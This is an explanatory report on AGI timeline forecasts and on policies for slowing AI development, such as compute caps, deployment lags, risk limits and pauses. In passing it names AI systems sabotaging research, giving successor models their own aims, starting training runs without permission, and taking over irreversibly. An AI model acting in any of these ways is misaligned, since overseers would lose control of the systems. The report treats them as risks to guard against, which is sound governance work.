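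The 2050 date therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who gave the median expert's answer to every question would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. The panel's AGI also has to beat strong professionals, while a TED-AI has to match the very best, so the panel expects an easier milestone to arrive later. Waiting for a commercial product and for most of the panel to agree could add some time, but hardly two decades.

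Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Forecasts on prediction sites were closer to those of the AI Futures Project. In December 2025, an aggregate of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

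| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Date and probability | Assumes no slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Yes |
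| Patel | November 2026 | TED-AI | By 2030, plausibly in 2027; no probability given | Not stated |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Not stated |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | Not stated |
| Metaculus and Manifold | December 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 | No |
| Panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 50% by 2047, if before 2100 | No |
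| Panel, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 | No |

The forecasts from the panel and the prediction sites were made before METR's report and the mathematical results of the autumn, so they may have changed since. The people who forecast in November had seen both, but they are a small group who read and interview one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of names in the table suggests.

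### How accurate have these forecasters been?

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked specific predictions from their scenario *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they included. At 65%, a development that the scenario placed 13 months after publication would take 20 months. At that pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* set in 2027 would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

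The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%. The speed-up from AI was much further behind. By the authors' own estimate, it was 17% of what they had predicted, as a critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out. The critic argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, which do not directly measure what AI can do in practice. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

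Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the low figure mainly to having overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Nine months later, METR's report put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution grew extremely quickly in 2026, or the estimates of it are too poor to show whether the scenario is on track, or both.

The physicist and blogger titotal rejected the 2025 model's whole approach, arguing that it had neither a strong conceptual basis nor enough testing against real data to guide decisions. He declined to offer his own model because he thought precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident, and he recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that the team never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that they use other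 evidence themselves. The errors the team later corrected support titotal's doubts about the model's dates, but they don't show that the dates should be later, because the corrected model turned out to underestimate the speed-up from AI.

Kokotajlo's personal forecasts show how much a careful forecaster's dates can change. His median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, but by January 2026 it had moved later, to December 2030. His median for an AC then moved about two years earlier over eight months. Revisions this large would make it hard to detect a slowdown that postponed superintelligence by six months.

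Forecasters with later dates have often underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of the gold-medal result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The 2026 panel made a similar mistake. Its median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

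The same experts expected AI's time horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. The time horizons METR measures at 50% success have recently doubled about every four months. If the time horizon at 80% success grows equally fast, it would rise from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours in less than six months.

Earlier models based on computing power also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and Tom Davidson's later model predicted AGI in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that both were close on spending and the price of computing power, but their estimates of algorithmic progress were too low, at about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth produces a 3.7-fold gain, while 200% produces a 243-fold gain. With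 updated data, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

This record gives reason to doubt the panel's forecast of 2050, but it doesn't show that the November forecasts are right. Most of the surprises came from tests with clear answers and from measurable inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. The panel could keep underestimating test scores and still be right that AI will take decades to master every profession.

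### Do the forecasts already include a slowdown?

The AI Futures Project did not decide until August 2026 whether its forecasts should allow for slowdowns by governments and others. Its earlier documents implied that they did, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had assumed the opposite. They then decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the difference between their older and newer dates could therefore come from this change in what they were forecasting.

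In his interview, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, assuming that nobody slows development. He also thinks the risk of an AI takeover within the year is closer to 10% than to 1%. That estimate allows for some chance that companies slow down, since he says the risk would be significantly higher if they went ahead at full speed.

Panel respondents and users of prediction sites forecast what will actually happen, so they should give later dates if they expect a treaty, a financial crash or strict regulation to delay AI. For example, if someone thinks SAR has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out, their forecast for that date should be 80% of 50%, or 40%.

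A planned delay can be added directly to a forecast that assumes no slowdown, such as the AI Futures Project's. But adding two years to the panel's date of 2050 could count part of the delay twice, since some respondents may already have chosen later dates because they expected governments to intervene.

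## How can AI development be slowed on purpose?

To build more capable models, AI companies need computing power, human researchers and, increasingly, AI systems. A slowdown has to restrict at least one of these inputs or require safeguards that make them less productive, as Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Most proposals restrict computing power, because outsiders can check it more easily than they can check ideas. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, how much computing power a company has and how it divides that power between training and running models.

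There is no agreed way to slow development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing a speed and changing it as conditions change, while a pause stops progress and later restarts it, but thinks nobody yet knows how to put pacing into practice. The main methods are:

| Method | What still advances | What auditors must measure | Effect on the self-improvement loop |
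|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the capability research share | Capabilities, more slowly; customer services; safety research | How the company uses all its computing power | Fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers, starting at once |
| Cap on the size of training runs | Algorithms, smaller models and improvements to existing models | How much calculation goes into each model | Delays larger models while better algorithms accumulate |
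| Deployment lag | Training of new models; customer use | Which models do AI research, and how old they are | Each new model joins the research later |
| Capability level that companies may not pass without meeting safety conditions | Everything below that level; safety research | Capabilities of unreleased models; quality of safeguards | None below the level; stops the loop there until the company meets the conditions |
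| Complete halt | Customer use; the stock of chips; safety research, if the rules allow it | That no computing power trains or improves models | Stops the loop for as long as the halt lasts |

Governments can apply most of these methods all the time or only under certain conditions. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives a 10% cap throughout takeoff as an example of an unconditional slowdown. If the cap instead depended on risk assessments, one company might have to slow down while another did not.

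### Moving computing power away from capability research

The capability research share is the fraction of a company's computing power it uses to make its models more capable. Larsen and Dean want companies to measure this share, prove it to outsiders and then lower it.

A company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would include the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. Depending on the job, it would also list the model, code or data involved. For customer conversations, the log would include whether the company later used them for training.

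The company then converts time on its different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else. AI classifiers do part of the sorting and people do the rest. Capability research includes experimenting with algorithms, producing and filtering training data, training stronger models, and running any AI agents that help with these tasks. The company also estimates how much of its computing power is idle, for example in spare machines or racks not yet switched on.

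Next, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean propose that it also publish an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research. An independent auditor checks the report. Larsen and Dean also want penalties for false reports, so they suggest eventually including the figures in the company's financial disclosures.

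Once outsiders can trust the figures, the company moves computing power from capability research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean give the following shares of computing power as an example.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
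| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The table leaves out a small amount of customer use that feeds back into training. Larsen and Dean count this use as capability research, which brings the total to 66% before the change and 20% after. The company can sell customers most of the freed computing power, so it loses less money than if the chips stood idle.

If the cap affected only experiments, research would slow by less than the cut in compute. Cotra's formula gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so research would run at √(20/66), or 55%, of its former speed. But AI researchers also run on the capped computing power. If AI did all the research and the number of AI researchers fell in the same proportion as the experiments, research would run at 30% of its former speed. A cap should therefore slow research more as AI takes over more of it. Tadepalli thinks extra experiment compute probably contributed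 to Anthropic's acceleration, and sees this as another reason to restrict such compute.

However, if a cap limits only the share of computing power used for research, the amount can still grow. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company whose computing power doubles every six months. After about ten months, a 20% share would provide as much research computing power as the original 66% share did. That would still be less than a third of what the company would have had without the cap, but its research could speed up again unless the cap kept falling. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

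Companies could manipulate these disclosures, and Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported a share of 15% could really be using 21%.

### Where does capability research end and safety research begin?

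Some safety work also makes models more capable. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer, but also more useful to the company's AI researchers. Studying why a model makes mistakes could help prevent dangerous behaviour and also show researchers how to train a stronger successor. Auditors cannot always tell in advance whether a project will improve safety more than capability.

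*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) looks for a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still slows progress when companies adapt to it. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet both requirements, but it would leave companies no room under a cap for safety research or customers. Westover and Sheffield think customer access helps to spread power and knowledge of what AI can do. They accept that any narrower definition will have fuzzy boundaries. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let work that speeds up AI escape the cap. They worry less about activities that need little computing power.

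Larsen and Dean also count work that improves both safety and capabilities as capability research. This makes the cap more reliable, but some valuable safety research then has to compete with ordinary capability research for the same limited computing power.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and to publish that research, including most of its code. Publication is meant to discourage companies from using this computing power for capability research, since they would pay the full cost but share the benefits with their rivals. However, companies might keep their best algorithms out of the published experiments, which would then teach researchers less about the newest models. The paper suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, which would do little harm even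 if all of it advanced capabilities, and raising it to about 25% if the arrangement works.

In their model of the full policy, 70% of computing power goes to customers, 25% to published safety research and 5% to capability research. The model also assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% used on them directly, which doubles the effective share for capability research to 10%. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) likewise finds that fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, except when safety work also advances capabilities.

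### Limiting the size of training runs

A government could instead limit how much calculation goes into training any one model. It would need to know about large training runs before they start. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes that companies in the United States register every run that uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform.

A limit on training runs leaves companies free to look for better algorithms, so effective compute would keep growing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in their language models, and estimated how much computing power each had taken to develop. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone would have a limited effect on this kind of progress. The effect might grow, because the computing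 power needed for the more demanding improvements has doubled each year.

Training has also become harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, explains that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, 90–99% of training compute went into the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Companies now also improve models by generating artificial training data, having them learn from other models' output, and training them to reason step by step. Regulators would have to decide which of these calculations count towards the limit, a problem that *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) discusses.

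Lifland warns that delaying only training runs would create a "software overhang", a stock of better algorithms that companies have not yet used in a large model. If a company had to wait two years for permission to train while algorithms improved threefold a year, its next model would get the ninefold gain all at once. Rivals could also steal the unused algorithms during the wait. Lifland therefore thinks a slowdown works much better if it restricts software research as well as training.

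### Deployment lags

Under a deployment lag, companies may keep training new models but have to wait before using them for AI research. If the lag is nine months, a company's researchers can only use models that finished training at least nine months ago. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) also considers a freeze, which bars models above a set capability level from doing AI research. Either rule could apply only to use inside the company or also keep the restricted models from customers.

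A lag between training a model and using it for research lengthens each round of self-improvement. If training takes four months and the lag is nine, at least 13 months pass between the start of a training run and the new model's first research. The company can still run as many experiments as before and hire more people, so progress continues, but with older AI models doing research.

Requiring a company to do its research with an older model slows the research more when models are improving quickly. In Gan's scenario, AI at the end of takeoff does research ten times as fast as AI at the start, with the same computing power. If the company has to use a model that trails its latest one by a tenth of the capability gained during takeoff, research runs at 79% of full speed. If the model trails by half, research runs at 32%. Without restrictions, AI makes the second half of that gain in the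 last three months, so a lag of fixed length would have most of its effect late in takeoff.

Lifland and colleagues see it as an advantage that a lag would have little downside without an intelligence explosion, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might then accept the rule. The lag would also delay when AI could sabotage research or give the next model its own aims. If the lag applied only inside companies, the public would often get a new model before the company used it for research, which would give society more time to respond.

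But extra time late in takeoff is useful only if safety research makes progress. Gan assumes that half the danger comes from operating powerful models, and that this half grows with every month they run. If safety research achieved nothing, a lag that used up a year of the lead over rivals would raise the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. Minimum shares for customers and safety research that used up the same lead would raise it by only 5.4 points, because more of the time they add comes while models are weaker. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they show why people who agree on the need for a slowdown can disagree about when it should happen.

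To enforce a lag, auditors have to know which models the company runs, what work those models do, and whether the company has any computing power the auditors can't see. Lifland therefore considers audited compute disclosures necessary, or at least highly desirable, for deployment lags as well as for caps.

### Requiring safety conditions before further progress

A government can also let development continue until AI reaches a certain capability level, then forbid further progress until the company developing it meets safety conditions. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests setting that level at AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Forethought thinks this would probably require AI to automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. If software efficiency used to double every year, it would then double three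 times a year, an eightfold increase.

The conditions could require the company to keep control over its own research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies understand the safety-critical details of training and testing even after AI takes over that work. It also recommends that they be able to detect AI agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting training runs without permission.

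The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed an "if-then" version in August 2026. Experts would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from that research into safety, customer services or new applications. IFP thinks clear thresholds might help people compromise when they disagree about how much AI can speed up research. Those who expect little acceleration would expect the restrictions never to apply.

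This method does nothing to slow self-improvement below the threshold. If progress were accelerating, a company could go from well below the threshold to well above it between two assessments, so auditors would have to test unreleased models often. The government would also need the power to stop companies that didn't meet the conditions, and a way to check that they weren't continuing the forbidden work in any of their data centres.

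Lifland and colleagues would rather limit risk directly. Independent assessors with as much access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. In their example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. The policy could reduce that chance to about 40%. Three companies each running a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together create a risk of about 42%. Lifland and colleagues call the 1% limit "enormously high" and contrast it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

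A limit on risk makes the arrival of superintelligence harder to forecast than a fixed share of computing power does, because development has to wait for safety research to succeed. As Gan explains, a fixed share determines the speed of research regardless of what safety research achieves, but leaves the risk uncertain. In Gan's scenario, a risk limit that causes a one-year delay when safety research goes as expected causes a delay of 25 months if that research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

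### A complete halt

Auditors can check a complete halt more easily than the other restrictions. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies could be required to use all their computing power to serve customers, so auditors would not need to judge the purpose of any research. Gan also considers a halt in which companies move computing power from capability research to safety research. This would make better use of the time, but auditors would again have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

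A halt stops AI from speeding up AI research, but companies can keep adding computing power in the meantime, which makes research faster once the halt ends. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root. A 12-month halt at the start of an 18-month takeoff would delay the end of takeoff by only about five months. If computing power also stopped growing during the halt, the delay would be the full 12 months.

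### The August 2026 proposals

*How to pace the US frontier*, written in about a week, combines several of these methods in a tentative plan for the US government. Lifland and colleagues recommend starting with the policy that needs the least preparation. The government could order a temporary halt, then replace it with either minimum shares for customers and safety research or a nine-month deployment lag. It would add the limit on risk once it had capable assessors.

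They consider a well-run limit on risk the best policy because it slows companies only when doing so makes them safer. A constant cap on research causes most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. They would rather have that extra time late in takeoff, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. A limit on risk also gives companies a reason to reduce danger in ways that don't slow them down, such as withdrawing a model that has misbehaved. Companies might even agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient.

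They also give reasons to prefer simpler rules. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked. A cap on computing power applies to every company equally, and outsiders can more easily tell if officials make an exception. Assessors who focus on the next few months might also give companies too little reason to fund long-term safety research.

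In August, the group recommended choosing either a deployment lag or minimum shares. Two of its members, Lifland and Dean, have since put more emphasis on computing power. In late November, they judged caps on research computing power to be about as good as lags, or slightly better, and they now think the best policy would combine the two if politics allowed it. The cap would start slowing research at once by limiting how many AI researchers a company could run. The lag would limit how capable those researchers were and would matter more as progress sped up.

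The August plan calls for strong restrictions by the time AI reaches roughly the level of an Automated Coder (AC). Its authors disagree about whether to impose them sooner. Earlier restrictions would delay the AC but lengthen the takeoff after it by less than later ones would, so the extra time would come while AI was weaker. But a government that waited for the AC might not recognise it until AI had already become more dangerous.

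## How much time would a slowdown add?

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on the capability research share, starting in January 2027, would cause a delay of roughly one year, though they have little confidence in any single detail of their proposal. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to set up a more durable policy.

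*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure for a Californian bill that combines a cap with a deployment lag. It says the bill might gain a year or so, but calls this quite optimistic. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the lag, so its effect depends heavily on what the legislature chooses.

A simple calculation shows how a 15% cap could produce a delay of about a year, and which assumptions matter most.

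### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose takeoff lasts 18 months if a company uses half of its computing power for capability research. Suppose also that progress is proportional to the research compute the company has used since takeoff began, and that the cap starts on the first day of takeoff.

If the company's total compute stays constant, using half of it for research over 18 months is equivalent to using all its chips for 9 months. Under a 15% cap, research would take 60 months to use the same amount of compute, so the cap stretches takeoff from 18 months to 5 years.

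But AI companies keep adding chips. If total compute triples every year, with or without the cap, the company catches up much sooner. The length of the capped takeoff in years, T, then follows from

0.15 × (3^T − 1) = 0.5 × (3^1.5 − 1).

The right-hand side is the research compute the company would have used in 18 months without the cap. Solving for T gives about 2.5 years, so the delay is about one year instead of three and a half.

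This matches Larsen and Dean's estimate but only weakly supports it, because other reasonable inputs give different answers. For instance, the company in their example starts with 66% of its compute on capability research. With that share, the delay would be about 14 months.

Doubling research compute also may not double the speed of research. Cotra and Gan both assume that research speed grows only with the square root of the relevant compute, which would mean the cap delays the end of takeoff by about 8 months. Research speed should be closer to proportional to compute once AI does most of the research, since the AI researchers run on the capped chips too. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. That is between square-root and proportional scaling, and would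 make the delay about 10 months.

The next table applies the illustration to other caps.

| Cap on capability research share | Delay if total compute is constant | Delay if total compute triples yearly | Delay if compute triples and progress follows its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 20% | 27 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 15% | 42 months | 12 months | 8 months |
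| 10% | 72 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 5% | 162 months | 23 months | 17 months |

When compute triples yearly, even a very strict cap adds less than two years. Cheating or audit errors would reduce the delay further. If a company reported 15% but used 21%, the delay would fall from 12 months to about 8 in the proportional case. That discrepancy is within the range of error that Larsen and Dean expect even from strong auditing.

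The illustration leaves out AI speeding up AI research, but this may matter less than it seems. In Gan's takeoff model, which includes this effect, self-improvement makes each capability level easier to reach by the same factor with or without a cap. If the uncapped takeoff lasts 18 months, the delay from a given cap depends only on how fast research compute grows and how much it speeds up research. Gan assumes that compute quadruples yearly and that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute. Under those assumptions, a 15% cap adds about 7 months, and the company would have to cut its research share from 50% to 7.7% to add a full year.

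### Why a cap on the share wears off

If compute triples yearly, 15% of the company's compute equals the original 50% after about 13 months. From then on, the company has at least as much research compute as it would have had at the start of an uncapped takeoff. Even if it had made no progress until then, it could follow the uncapped path 13 months late. The cap therefore can't cause a delay of more than 13 months, even if takeoff would have lasted many years without it. In general,

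longest possible delay in years = log(share without the cap / share with the cap) / log(yearly growth factor of compute).

The assumption that compute triples each year is plausible but uncertain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that the dollar value of this stock was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. Computing power should grow faster than dollar value because chips improve. It would triple each year if a dollar bought about 36% more computing power every year.

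*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training compute has grown faster than that, by around 4.5 times a year. The illustration depends on the growth of a company's total compute, which may be slower. In the proportional case, a 15% cap would cause a delay of about 15 months if total compute grew 2.2 times a year, or about 9 months if it grew 4.5 times a year.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow because larger data centres take longer to plan and build. It estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing a product. At the 2.2-fold rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it to around 2035. If this is right, a cap on the share would last longer.

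A government could avoid the problem by capping the amount of research compute instead of the share. If it held the amount at 15% of the company's first-day total, takeoff would take 5 years in the proportional case, even if total compute tripled every year. With that growth, the permitted share would fall to 5% after one year and about 1.7% after two. By then, nearly all of the company's chips would be used for other work, so the company could greatly speed up its capability research if it broke the rule.

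Another option is to slow the growth of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons. Over two years, time horizons would grow 8-fold if they doubled every eight months, compared with 64-fold if they doubled every four. The delay from slower compute growth increases each year, unlike the delay from a cap on the share.

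The paper found some support for this relationship within two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. However, the theory describes a period when people still did most AI research. If AI can improve its own software quickly on a fixed stock of chips, slowing the supply of chips would add much less time.

### What a pause does to later speed

If companies keep installing chips during a pause, they restart with much more computing power than they had when they stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies this compute overhang with a model of takeoff from an Automated Coder (AC) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

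The model tracks compute, capability and safety knowledge. Compute doubles every six months, whatever the company does. Capability is 0 at the AC and 1 at TED-AI, and it rises according to

speed of capability gains = research productivity of current AI × √(research compute).

As in Gan's earlier papers, research productivity rises tenfold during a full-speed takeoff of 18 months, and the second half of the capability scale takes only about 3 months.

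After a 12-month pause, compute has quadrupled, so the company does research twice as fast as it would at the same capability level without the pause. The figures below come from applying Gan's equation to pauses of different lengths, all starting at the AC.

| Length of pause | Takeoff after the restart | Time spent in the upper half of the capability scale | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 2.9 months | None |
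| 12 months | 11.2 months | 2.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 1.4 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | 21.6 months |

The overhang offsets almost seven months of a one-year pause. Longer pauses still postpone TED-AI, and each extra month adds more delay than the last, because less of takeoff remains for the company to speed up. But the rest of takeoff becomes extremely fast. After a three-year pause, the company goes through the upper half of the scale in less than a month, leaving little time to respond if something goes wrong.

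A company can preserve the full delay by using a smaller share of its compute for research after the pause. Once compute has quadrupled, one eighth of it equals half of the original amount. If the company limits research to that share, it goes through the original 18-month takeoff exactly one year late. The rules therefore have to continue after the pause, and companies have to obey them while most of their chips do other work.

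### Delay and danger

Whether a delay reduces risk depends on how the danger arises. Gan distinguishes two sources:

- State hazard comes from running a model that already exists. It builds up every month.
- Step hazard comes from creating a more capable model, which may behave in ways its developers did not foresee. It builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

A slowdown spreads the same capability gains over more months. Unless people use the extra time to make AI safer, this increases the total state hazard, which builds up over time, and leaves unchanged the total step hazard, which comes from the gains themselves. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues as long as companies keep running their models.

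Safety knowledge reduces both hazards at every later capability level. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a year of safety research at the usual 5% share of compute removes about 64% of all later danger. That reduction would easily outweigh the extra months of exposure in most of Gan's scenarios. But nobody has measured this effect, and Gan chose the figure to reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict risk limits could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

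The overhang works against this benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan's companion paper on competing companies, notes that a slower company reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge but spends more months at that level. If it speeds up after a pause, it keeps the knowledge from the pause but has less time to learn from the most capable models.

Some of the benefit requires no delay. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers a company that moves compute from its customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. In the main scenario, concentrating that safety work early in takeoff reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing when TED-AI arrives. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research, under the same limit on customer losses, gave a probability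 within one percentage point of this. A stricter policy could reduce the risk further, but customers would lose more.

### Does slowing down now make takeoff faster later?

An older objection to slowing AI is that progress would catch up as soon as the restrictions ended. If governments limited training runs while chips kept getting cheaper, companies could jump to much larger runs when the limit ended. Superintelligence might then arrive almost as early as it would have without the limit, but in a sudden leap instead of after a series of weaker systems that people could learn from. Leicht, who supports some forms of pacing, also thinks that halting AI and resuming in a worse position would be a blunder.

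Better algorithms can also accumulate. According to *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI*, unused software improvements affect the speed of takeoff more than any other overhang, because there are many of them and companies can use them up quickly. In the model, takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability, so reducing one overhang increases another. For example, if companies have fewer chips when takeoff begins, they must have reached that level with better software.

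Forethought applies the objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a delay of about ten years. In that scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while an international agreement holds back software. If each tenfold increase makes an explosion five times as fast, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as one without the agreement if the agreement broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

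These figures extend one relationship across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, so they are much less certain than they look. Some experiments and training runs take time however many chips a company has. If that sets a minimum length for each round of improvement, a takeoff of hours could become one of months, which would still be far faster than the takeoff people had avoided.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives a reason to doubt that progress would fully catch up after a pause. Impressive AI systems attract more researchers, who then speed up progress. During a pause there would be fewer new systems, so the field would end up smaller than it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts acknowledges that alarming capabilities can make people less willing to build stronger AI, but it expects new capabilities to speed up progress overall.

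In Gan's model, companies buy chips at the same rate during a pause. But investors might pay for fewer chips if AI models stopped improving, which would make the overhang smaller than in the table. This effect would be weaker under a cap that lets companies sell the freed compute to customers, since the extra revenue could pay for more chips.

Forethought suggests avoiding the overhang by pausing the growth of hardware and letting software improve slowly. Its main worry about this approach is that more efficient software could be harder to control. Companies with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, but with less compute they might turn to smaller models that reason in internal signals people can't read. Software is also easier to steal than chips, so secret projects could benefit from the software of legal ones.

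Forethought tentatively prefers to start by limiting hardware because that is easier to reverse. If a government limits chips and then finds software progress too dangerous, it can allow more chips later, although building them takes time. If it allows the chips first and then finds that it can't verify how companies use them, it would have to destroy extremely expensive data centres and factories.

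However, limiting hardware might create its own software overhang. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang* argues that companies with plenty of chips put little effort into finding hard-to-find improvements. A shortage could make them search harder for them. If some of the methods they found also worked at larger scale, then once chips were available again, AI could become more capable than it would have been without the shortage.

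The importance of the overhang also depends on what would happen without a slowdown. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But suppose that without a pause, a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, and the risk of extinction would be 10%. Letting chips accumulate during a pause could then cause a fast explosion and raise that risk considerably.

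### How overhang shortens a joint pause

Computing power that accumulates during a pause also makes cheating more attractive. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. There is less to learn as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months, rather than six, to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

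If both countries pause and the follower later restarts in secret, the gap in capability is the same as on the first day of the pause, but the follower has more chips. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it cheats after one year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and respond the longer the pause has lasted.

Both countries can compensate with more intensive inspections, but these cost more. In Gan's main example, each country gains more from the agreement than it spends on inspections as long as the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Even if both countries paused for that long, starting at the AC, the overhang would cancel about half of the delay. By Gan's equation, TED-AI would arrive only about 9 months later, unless the countries also limited research afterwards.

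The 18.9 months depend heavily on other inputs.

| Change to the main example | How long the agreement remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 months |
| Countries also verify that both do the same safety research | 25.5 months |
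| Follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never worthwhile |

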